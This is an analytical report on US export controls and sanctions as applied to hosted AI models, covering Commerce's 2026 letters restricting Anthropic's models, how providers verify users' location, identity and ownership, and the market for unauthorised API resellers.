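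The law firm Mayer Brown raises another objection in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the statute's definition, technology must be necessary for some other item, and the letter did not name one. Model weights would be easier to fit into the export rules, and a January 2025 rule would have controlled some of them, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Commerce was now trying to control the models themselves, which it had never done before.

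### Section 744.22 and military intelligence

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence for a particular export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be used for, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in such countries could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

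Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear some factual basis, but objects to the letter's scope. The section concerns a short list of countries, while the letter required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter contains no explanation of which military intelligence uses the models would enable.

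Commerce can partly justify a control wider than the list of countries by citing "diversion". A customer in Singapore can pass access on to someone in China, so a ban limited to the listed countries might achieve little. Diversion is a much weaker reason to cover a Canadian engineer working in Anthropic's own offices. If the risk of diversion always permitted a worldwide ban, the list would serve little purpose.

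### Whether access was an export

Both grounds require an export, re-export or transfer, and the quoted requirement did not mention remote access. Based on BIS's published opinions, Anthropic could have argued that it was allowed to keep answering foreign users as long as the weights stayed on its servers in the United States. Few companies would test that argument within 90 minutes when they could face criminal penalties. Commerce later confirmed the broader reading, which covers remote access, when it wrote in its second letter of permitting certain partners to "access" Mythos 5.

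*Harvard Law Review* argues that access to a model does not fit the rules on release, because a user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Mayer Brown also sees the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS lacks the power to control this access.

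Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of extracting abilities from its models in this way. If enough answers can be used to reproduce much of what a model does, judging each answer separately understates what access gives away.

*Harvard Law Review* responds with an analogy to compiled software. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. The analogy works well for foreign persons inside the United States but less well for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. Still, a foreign user of a hosted model receives no code. The distillation argument is also too broad, since it would make nearly every hosted model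 an export.

Commerce would have had a stronger case under either of two narrower theories. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to model weights, but a control on weights would have affected only staff with access to them, perhaps including the researchers who could fix the safeguards. Individual answers can also be controlled technology, as the turbine example shows, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably applies to answers that help with cyberattacks. That theory would support blocking certain answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, which was in dispute.

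Anthropic might also have had a defence under the EAR's exclusion for published software. *Harvard Law Review* calls this defence plausible. It seems weak for a hosted model, because Anthropic had distributed access rather than copies, and had given only a few partners access to Mythos 5.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that suitable safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the government had assessed the risk of diversion. The letter removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies.

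The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards. This makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who the users were, because it could vet a hundred institutions but not the public.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. The company promised to give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant bypasses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

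Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access. On 30 June no licence requirement remained, but Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other American and foreign partners. The foreign partners were waiting for the two to reach an informal agreement, with no published criteria to meet.

### The customer's lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the letter came from Legion LegalTech, an American maker of litigation software. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, in the federal court in Washington, DC. It asked the court to cancel the directive and stop the government from enforcing it.

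Legion LegalTech argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). This was a sensible argument because the act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. A claim that an agency exceeded its statutory powers has a better chance of surviving that exemption, but courts apply a demanding standard to it.

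Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. This argument is weaker because the exemption for informational materials limits sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and Commerce had relied on a different statute that has no such exemption.

The court seems not to have ruled on the merits. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the court with no directive to cancel. Judges normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, except when the government action was too short for a court to review and is likely to affect the same party again. Legion could reasonably have argued that 18 days was too short, but it would have had more trouble showing that Commerce was likely to cut off its model again.

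### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, then design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model met the threshold. The government could examine such a model for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly states that it creates no mandatory licence or clearance requirement.

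OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, went through a government review that same month. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and it said the government had asked for this. OpenAI described the arrangement as short-term and expected a wider release within weeks. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes pressure from the administration, and Axios reports that OpenAI considered the reviews unsustainable. There is no public sign that OpenAI received an is-informed letter. Commerce had shown the effect of such a letter two weeks earlier, so OpenAI may have cooperated without one.

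The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Conner lists basic facts that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

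This is a convincing description of June, when two companies limited the release of their best models until the government was satisfied, one under a formal order and the other on request. It is harder to judge whether the description fits the months since, because outsiders cannot read the terms or tell what happens to a developer that declines to take part. The framework may also be worse for developers than ordinary licensing, where an applicant for a BIS licence can read the rule, knows which agency decides and can appeal a refusal.

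### Cutting off foreign users in one evening

Anthropic's response shows how hard it is to apply a ban based on nationality to a consumer service. Blocking foreign network addresses would have stopped most users abroad, except those who hid their location, but not foreign persons inside the United States, who sign up with American addresses and payment cards. Anthropic could not identify them among hundreds of millions of users in one evening, so millions of Americans whom the letter did not mention also lost access.

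Keeping only verified business customers would not have worked either, because an American bank with one Indian programmer on a work visa would still have had a foreign person among its users. The letter of 26 June solved this by exempting whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation an account belonged to. A government that wants a provider to act quickly without shutting everyone out would do better to start with that kind of exemption.

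According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably so that it can comply with such an order. The shutdown also affected the cloud platforms that sell its models. After the controls ended and Anthropic reopened its own service, it still had to restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms.

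A lawful contract with an American provider does not guarantee foreign customers access to its models. Semafor reports that European officials are frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their contracts and plan for the sudden loss of a model. A second American provider with a similarly capable model would be of limited use as a backup, because Commerce could send it the same letter.

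### Whether the letters are a precedent

An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it. No court has approved the theory behind this one, and Commerce abandoned the control before having to defend it. A later court would have little reason to treat the letter as an interpretation of the EAR, because Commerce did not explain in it why access to a hosted model is an export. BIS did give reasons in its three opinions, which were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June.

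The November rule on remote access to chips also suggests that the letter did not change BIS's general position, since BIS could have stated the June theory there and did not.

The letters are still a precedent in Hoefer's practical sense, in which individual enforcement decisions accumulate until they work like a rule. Commerce forced two models off the market within hours, and Anthropic chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring faster results than a lawsuit. That is probably right for a single company that needs a quick resolution, but if every provider follows the advice, no court will decide whether the government had the power to issue the order.

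Mayer Brown offers a broad and a narrow reading of Commerce's action. On the broad reading, any foreign use of an American AI service could need a licence, and so could the work of foreign staff who maintain it. On the narrow reading, Commerce was concerned only with unusually dangerous cyber abilities. The later evidence fits the narrow reading better, so a provider should prepare for a letter if it is about to release a model with exceptional offensive cyber abilities.

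BIS has a more standard way to impose such a control. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary Commerce Control List category for items that BIS has not yet classified. A published entry would set technical thresholds that every developer could check before release. But it would not by itself settle whether a foreign user who only sends questions to the model receives the item.

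## Finding out where users are and who they are

Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026 because it could not tell which of its users were foreign persons. Most of the checks AI providers have designed look for a user's location, which is weak evidence of citizenship.

A provider normally starts with a list of the countries it serves. It checks the network address of each request against that list, and it may ask for a phone number or a payment card. It can also screen customers' names against sanctions lists, ask some users for identity documents, and repeat some of these checks after sign-up. Each of these steps lets through some people the provider must refuse and turns away others it could lawfully serve.

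### The published lists

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where customers may use its API. In May 2026 the list omitted China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. It included Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the occupied regions. OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded countries, so outsiders have to infer why a country is missing.

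Google had a similar list for its Gemini API in June 2026, but it included Venezuela and omitted Afghanistan and Myanmar, which OpenAI serves. It also omitted French Polynesia, which no sanctions programme explains. Google suggests that developers in unlisted places try Vertex AI, its cloud platform, so businesses there may still be able to buy access to the model.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to follow its policy on supported regions and to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity. Anthropic normally gives 30 days' notice before ending a contract, but it can end one immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. By September 2025, companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already could not use its commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

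Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud platform. Microsoft's *Region support* lists the regions where it hosts models and processes data, not where customers may be. A customer in one country can use a model hosted in another.

The French company Mistral seems to have no public country list. RGB.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*, a page on an Iranian technology reference site, reported in August 2026 that it had found none. Mistral relies on promises from its customers. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) forbid any use that breaks sanctions or export control laws. Its business terms of September 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, require customers to follow the trade laws of the EU, the United States and Singapore. These clauses give Mistral a reason to close an account but do not help it find out where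 the customer is.

American providers also use such clauses, and some are stricter than the law. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid using its services "in or for the benefit of" any country under US embargo. Someone in Toronto who asks ChatGPT to translate a letter for a cousin in Tehran arguably breaks the contract, although OFAC licenses online translation for people in Iran. The terms also forbid users to enter information that needs a government licence for release or export, which would include controlled design data.

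### Excluded by law or by choice

Comparing the lists with OFAC's broad embargoes shows how many of the omissions were the providers' own decision.

| Place | Broad US embargo, October 2026 | OpenAI's API, May 2026 | Google's Gemini API, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, Cuba, North Korea | Yes | Not served | Not served |
| Syria | No | Not served | Not served |
| Russia, Belarus | No | Not served | Not served |
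| China, Hong Kong | No | Not served | Not served |
| Venezuela | No | Not served | Served |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | No | Served | Not served |

EU law bars a provider's Irish subsidiary from serving Russian companies, and US and UK law bar certain services, but none of the three imposes a blanket ban on offering a chatbot to private individuals in Russia. A provider that leaves Russia off its list of supported countries therefore restricts more access than the law requires.

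China is the clearest case of a provider restricting access by choice. No US, EU or UK sanctions rule prevents an ordinary Chinese company from using a hosted model for ordinary work. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the company's regional restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks", but cites no law that forbids sales to China. Its discussion of China is mostly about security and competition. It says that local law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude's answers to train rival models. It also extends the restriction to Chinese-controlled companies abroad.

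The law still has some influence on that choice. A provider that serves Chinese customers has to watch for military intelligence or weapons uses. If it refuses the whole country, it has much less to watch for. China also regulates generative AI services offered to its public, which makes it harder for a foreign company to offer a chatbot there lawfully.

OpenAI's policy excluded China before the company enforced it. In June 2024, news reports said that OpenAI would take extra measures against API traffic from unsupported countries, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*. Microsoft kept offering the same models, hosted elsewhere, to eligible customers in China. Some months later it closed individual subscriptions in mainland China and kept only enterprise customers, citing local regulatory requirements, as Feng reported in *Microsoft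 closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*.

A company may also leave out a country for reasons unrelated to security. Canada was not among the 95 countries where Anthropic opened Claude.ai in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada*.

### Network addresses

The provider looks up each request's network address in a database that matches blocks of addresses with places, and refuses the request if the place is not on its list of allowed places. This check costs the provider little, works for free accounts and requires no action from the user. It shows where the connection seems to join the internet, which is usually near the user. But roaming phones often send their data through the home network, so a French subscriber visiting Moscow may appear to be in France.

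IP geolocation databases identify countries much more reliably than cities. *IP Geolocation Databases: Unreliable?* (Poese, Uhlig, Kaafar and colleagues, 2011) compared several free and commercial databases and tested them against the known locations of addresses at a large European internet provider. It concluded that the databases could claim accuracy for countries but certainly not for cities. The study is old and covers one network, so it is a poor guide to today's error rates. The difference matters in Ukraine, where a provider may serve Kyiv but not occupied Donetsk, so knowing a user's country is not enough.

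People can also hide their location by sending traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay. Weinberg, Cho, Christin and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, tested 2,269 relay servers that seven companies advertised as being in 222 countries and territories. They timed signals between the servers and computers in known places, since the travel time limits how far apart the two can be. A third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. The location databases still tended to agree with the advertisements.

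When a user connects through a relay, even a correct database entry gives the provider only the relay's location. The provider can at most recognise the address as a relay and refuse it or ask for more proof. These measures also affect people who use a VPN for privacy and employees whose company routes all its traffic through one office.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers that they may be unable to log in while visiting an unsupported country. Some still see the login error after they get home, and OpenAI advises them to clear the browser's cache and cookies or try another browser. The error apparently depends partly on data stored in the browser, so a Berlin resident back from a week in Minsk can look like a user in Belarus.

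*403 Forbidden* (2018), the best study of how often websites block whole countries, predates AI chatbots. McDonald, Bernhard, Valenta and colleagues requested the 10,000 most popular websites from thousands of connections in 177 countries, then tested a sample from the top million. To distinguish these blocks from government censorship, they looked for the refusal pages that large hosting networks show when a site owner blocks a country. They found blocking in nearly every country, most often in Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia. Finance and banking sites blocked those five countries especially often, probably because of US sanctions.

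The United States had revoked its broad embargo on Sudan in October 2017, a year before the study appeared. The blocks that remained there suggest that website owners were slow to lift them, though some may have had other reasons to keep them.

### Phone numbers and payment cards

A phone check establishes that the user can receive messages on a number from a supported country. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, every new Claude user must receive a code by text on such a number, without exception, and Anthropic does not accept landlines or internet-phone numbers. OpenAI's requirements are lighter. According to its *What does phone verification look like?*, new ChatGPT users no longer need a phone number, but developers need one for their first API key.

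A phone number check doesn't establish where the user is now. Someone who moves from London to Moscow can keep a British number for years. The check can also exclude people the law does not, such as a Syrian refugee in Germany who has kept a Syrian number, or anyone without a mobile phone.

A payment card provides a little more information, because its first digits identify the issuing bank, which has normally checked the customer's identity. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country. This can shut out a Russian citizen who lives lawfully in Spain but still pays from a Russian account. Payment checks are also useless for free accounts, including the one the person in Tehran wants to open. The Singapore company passes because it has a local card.

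### Names on sanctions lists

Screening software compares a customer's name with the lists of blocked persons. It has to accept near matches, because people spell the same Arabic or Russian name in several ways in Latin letters. Looser matching flags more innocent people. An employee then has to compare birth dates, addresses or passport numbers, which a provider may not have.

A provider that has only an email address and an invented user name can do almost no screening. Even an accurate company name is not enough, because OFAC blocks some companies, and the whole Iranian government, without listing every one by name. The Moscow engineering company passes a name check against all three lists, yet the provider must refuse its contract because the company is established in Russia.

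Screening works better for business customers. OpenAI's *API organization verification* describes a review that may use official business registers, company documents and compliance screening. A register would show that the Moscow company is Russian even if its programmers used a Kazakh phone number and a server in Frankfurt.

### Identity documents

Identity verification gives the strongest evidence of who users are, but is also the most burdensome for them. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing it for a few uses, and that users may see a request when they open certain features or during routine checks. They must hold up a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans or digital documents. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when reviewing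 an appeal.

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an organisation that passed gained access to advanced models, and one person's document could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI now allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, and requires a document from a supported country.

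That requirement turns a location rule into something close to a nationality rule. For example, an Iranian student in Toronto whose only passport is Iranian cannot verify an account with it, even though OFAC's ban on services to Iran does not cover everyday use in Canada. A Canadian driving licence might work if OpenAI accepts it for a foreign citizen. Developers seem unsure how the rule works for Russians. In the OpenAI forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, the best answer one participant found was that the system had a category for Russian internal passports.

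Document checks also fail for ordinary reasons. Anthropic lists blurred photographs, expired documents and technical faults among the causes, and gives users several attempts. A developer complained in *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)* that OpenAI had rejected their application and allowed no second attempt.

A driving licence would confirm the name and address of the engineer in California but would not reliably show citizenship. A passport would show one citizenship, but a different one may matter under export law. A provider that wants to release controlled turbine data to verified Americans has to ask for proof of citizenship or permanent residence, because an ordinary identity check does not establish either.

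### Checks after sign-up

A user who signs up in Istanbul may be in Tehran a month later, and a company may be added to a sanctions or export control list after it opens an account. OFAC has made clear that checking users only at sign-up is not enough. In its 2022 settlement with Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, it noted that the company had stopped people in embargoed places from opening accounts but had not blocked later transactions from those places.

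OFAC prescribes no single procedure for locating or identifying users. Its fullest advice on location data is *Sanctions Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry* (2021), which recommends using IP addresses to block users in embargoed places, checking those addresses against known VPNs, and looking for improbable logins, such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan. OFAC wrote this for virtual currency businesses, but the same reasoning applies to AI providers, which also have login records. A provider that stores IP addresses for security but ignores them for sanctions compliance would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know where its users were.

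Repeat checks are more burdensome when they require documents. OpenAI says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it occasionally asks existing users to prove they are eligible and makes no exceptions. A user who has built a business on the API may then lose access because of an expired passport. Anthropic may also ban an account after verification if it finds that someone created it from an unsupported location, though the user can appeal.

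For software that its Russia sanctions cover, the UK government suggests that companies consider adding "no-Russia" clauses and clauses requiring extra controls to their contracts, collecting more data on end users, and reviewing existing practice, such as what they supply to Russian subsidiaries. It presents these as options and says the best approach depends on the circumstances. DLA Piper's *New UK trade sanctions on Russia restrict transfers of software and technology* (2025) adds that the covered software includes industrial design programs, so the suggestions apply directly to products like the one the Moscow company wants to build.

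A British provider needs to know both where people live and where they will use the product, because a person can be "connected with Russia" without being there. If an engineer who lives in Kazan spends a week in London, for example, a network address would show only London.

### What the checks cost, with invented numbers

Suppose that one million people living in supported countries and 10,000 living in places under embargo try to open accounts in one month. The rates below are invented, and outsiders do not know the real ones.

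The network check stops 80 per cent of the people in embargoed places and wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of other users. A phone check then stops half of the remaining people in embargoed places, but 2 per cent of the remaining permitted users have no suitable number. The provider could then ask everyone left for an identity document, which would stop 70 per cent of the remaining people in embargoed places, while 3 per cent of the permitted users would fail or give up. Or it could ask only the 10,600 accounts with warning signs, of which 600 belong to people in embargoed places.

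| Check | Permitted users turned away | People in embargoed places stopped | People in embargoed places still admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 5,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Phone number, after the network check | 19,900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Documents from everyone left | 29,253 | 700 | 300 |
| Documents only from accounts with warning signs | 300 | 420 | 580 |

The network check turns away fewer permitted users than prohibited ones. The phone check turns away about 20 permitted users for each prohibited user it stops, and universal document checks turn away about 42. The later checks do worse mainly because few prohibited users are left by then, while even a small error rate among nearly a million permitted users turns away many people. Selective document checks avoid most of these errors, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic ask for documents only in some cases. But they leave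 580 prohibited users with access, and under strict liability each unlicensed service to one of them could be a violation.

The table also counts everyone in an embargoed place as someone the provider must refuse. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 are private individuals in Iran who want only translation, which OFAC licenses. If the network check stops them at the same rate as the rest, it refuses 2,400 of them. The provider could then lawfully have served 7,400 of the 13,000 people it refused at the first step.

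### People whom the law lets a provider serve

The person in Tehran is one of those 2,400. The law allows an American provider to translate the letter, but Iran is not on OpenAI's or Google's list of supported countries, and Anthropic does not sell to companies there. RGB.ir did not find Iran on any supported-country list published by the other model makers it covers, and it recommends models with downloadable weights to its Iranian readers.

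A provider has understandable reasons to refuse. The licence clearly covers only part of what a chatbot does, and building a translation-only product would bring little return because its customers would struggle to pay. OFAC can also penalise a provider for serving the wrong person in Iran, but does not penalise it for refusing someone it could lawfully serve. Because a general licence permits service without requiring it, OFAC's stated aim of supporting the free flow of information depends on companies choosing to use the licence.

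The argument for refusing private users in Russia is weaker, because the law permits most of their everyday uses. But it is hard to tell a private person from an employee who uses a personal account for company work. A provider could exclude most serious business use by limiting Russian accounts to the consumer application and refusing API access. A few companies would still get through, and a provider may reasonably decide to refuse private users as well rather than take that risk. That is a commercial decision, however, and the provider should not tell Russian users that the law requires it.

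Syria is a test of whether access returns after the legal obstacle is removed. OFAC no longer counts it among the territories under broad embargo. *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a post on OpenAI's forum, cites a December 2025 Treasury announcement that the trade embargo had ended. In mid-2026, neither OpenAI nor Google listed Syria as a supported country. In another thread, *OpenAI availability in Syria*, a developer asked why the block remained. Only other users seem to have replied, guessing that the reason was compliance work or a lack of infrastructure.

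Providers may have good reasons for the delay, since some Syrians remain on sanctions lists and export controls are a separate body of law to check. But the same is true of many countries on both lists of supported countries. If providers still leave Syria out long after the embargo has ended, a clearer OFAC licence for chatbots in Iran might not bring them back there either.

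## Resellers, cloud platforms and affiliated companies

Location and identity checks cover the account holder, who is often not the person reading the model's answer. A business customer may build the model into a product for its own users. A cloud platform may sell the model under its own contracts, a subsidiary may use it on behalf of a parent in another country, and a reseller may pass on access without the provider's agreement. Sanctions and export controls still apply to the service and the answer, but the provider depends on someone else to know who the reader is.

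### Cloud platforms

A customer who uses a model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud normally has a contract with the platform, which holds the customer's name, payment details and login records. All three are US companies, so they must comply with OFAC's rules themselves. The model provider and the platform can agree which of them screens customers and who bears the cost if the screening fails, but their agreement does not bind OFAC or BIS, which can pursue either company for its own part in the service.

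The two companies may also refuse different people. Microsoft kept serving eligible customers in China after OpenAI tightened its block there in 2024. Anthropic's September 2025 ownership rule seems to leave less room for such differences because, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, it covers more than Anthropic's direct customers.

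When two companies supply a model together, it is harder to say which one exports a controlled answer. The best argument for treating a provider as the exporter is that it develops the model, decides who gets access and receives the money. On a cloud platform, one company may develop the model while another runs it, admits the customers and collects the payments. The platform then looks more like the exporter, and the provider more like a software supplier to an American company. If the provider runs the model on its own machines and the platform only handles the billing, the provider is still more likely to be the exporter. BIS's cloud opinions do not cover this division of roles, so a provider that filters controlled information should require by contract that the platform run the same filters.

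Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through one account. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of unauthorised resale, treat such services as legitimate if they disclose where they send requests. But even a legitimate aggregator can leave the model provider without information about the user. In a joint advisory of 8 September on Chinese companies' copying of American models, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn that some aggregators automatically obscure data about their users.

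### How much ownership counts

With a subsidiary, the provider may know exactly who the customer is and still have to find out who owns it.

OFAC applies its 50 Percent Rule separately at each level of ownership. Suppose a blocked person owns half of a holding company in Shanghai, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Singapore. The holding company is blocked, so its whole stake counts and the Singapore firm is blocked too, even though the blocked person's economic share of that firm is only 30 per cent. If the same person owned 49 per cent of the holding company and nothing else, neither company would be blocked. Control without ownership is not enough under the rule, though OFAC urges caution with companies that a blocked person controls.

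EU asset freezes cover a company if a listed person owns at least half of it or controls it by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the board. The British test is similar, but its ownership threshold is more than half.

BIS's Entity List used to cover only the companies it named, not their separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS (2025) tried to change this with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The rule also covers the Military End-User List (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) describes it as aligning the EAR with OFAC's 50 per cent rule.

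Anthropic's rule depends on where the owner is based, not on whether the owner is on a list. It bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a jurisdiction Anthropic does not serve, including any more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a French company does not exceed that threshold, but the word "including" suggests that Anthropic could still refuse the venture if the Chinese company controlled it.

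| Test | Whose ownership matters | Threshold | Is control alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | Blocked persons | At least 50% | No |
| EU asset freezes | Listed persons | At least 50% | Yes |
| BIS Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Entities on certain BIS lists | At least 50% | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Companies headquartered in places it does not serve | More than 50% | Apparently |

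### Whether the Affiliates Rule came back

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025 with immediate effect, then suspended it from 10 November after trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but days earlier BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through 10 January 2027.

BIS did not explain why it chose two months, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two governments. BIS said it would consider public comments on the Affiliates Rule in later rulemaking, so the rule could return in a different form.

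If the suspended rule returns, its effect on hosted models will depend on what the customer receives. BIS's published opinions treat giving customers remote use of software as providing a service, so the rule would matter most for programs the provider sends to customers and for controlled technology in answers or technical support. National Law Review advises companies that cloud hosting, software deployment and remote support may need authorisation if a listed entity owns half or more of the customer's parent, or of a subsidiary that gets access to controlled technology. The suspension does not excuse a provider that knows its customer will pass controlled technology to a listed parent, because the parent is itself a recipient.

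### The Singapore company

The Singapore company belongs mostly to a Chinese parent, and neither is on a US, EU or British list.

OFAC's 50 percent rule doesn't stop the US provider from selling API access to the customer, as long as blocked persons own less than half of the customer's parent. The provider should check who owns the parent, since the parent could be blocked without appearing on any list. The Irish and British subsidiaries can also accept the customer unless a listed person owns or controls it.

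BIS's rules currently lead to the same answer, and the Affiliates Rule would not change it, because the parent isn't a listed entity. But the parent's status could change. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. If the parent were one of those firms and BIS listed it, the Singapore company would remain outside the restrictions until the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ended. The provider might then need a licence to send it a software update, even though the customer itself had not changed.

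Anthropic would refuse the company. It was the first US AI company to limit sales this way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The provider in the example has no such limit, so it may accept the customer for ordinary programming work.

The company would have more trouble if it wanted to run a model on its own hardware. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS's November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, except for certain users with a US-headquartered parent. The company would therefore need a licence to import the chips, even though it can use them remotely through an ordinary API without a licence.

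The provider's sign-up form has no field for the customer's owner, so the form alone would not reveal any of this. A company register may show the direct shareholder but not the companies above it. Asking business customers to name their ultimate parent would take little effort, and a false answer would give the provider a reason to close the account.

### The market for unauthorised access

An unauthorised reseller forwards its customers' requests through accounts that the provider did not open for resale. Researchers call these services shadow APIs or relays, and Chinese developers call them transfer stations.

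The best evidence of who uses shadow APIs comes from academic papers. Among papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects whose public code called a commercial language model. Twenty-one, or 23 per cent, used at least one shadow API. They then traced the same addresses through other public code and identified 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them, 116 of which were peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where providers restrict access.

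These numbers leave out everyone who does not publish code. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian (2026) found a much wider group of buyers that includes students, professors, hobbyists, software developers and companies. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that this is partly Chinese demand. The high use could also reflect a small, rich city with many technology firms, but it still suggests that a Singapore address alone is weak evidence of a Singapore user.

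Low prices explain part of the demand. Qian reports that a dollar's worth of model use usually sells for one yuan, or about 14 cents, a discount of about 86 per cent. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, attributes the discounts to abused free trials and sometimes to stolen credit cards. Some Chinese developers say that resellers earn their real profit by selling customers' conversations as training data, but Qian could not establish how common this is.

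Buyers have little recourse if something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the study appeared.

### What the buyers receive

A reseller can serve a different model from the one its customer paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three services by comparing the answers with the characteristic patterns of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match the model on sale.

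Such matches are not proof. One service's GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but lost only a few points of accuracy on a hard mathematics test on which a model that small should have done far worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its official pattern at all three services, but its accuracy on medical questions fell from 84 per cent to about 37 per cent. The researchers suspect that the services had cut the model's reasoning to save money.

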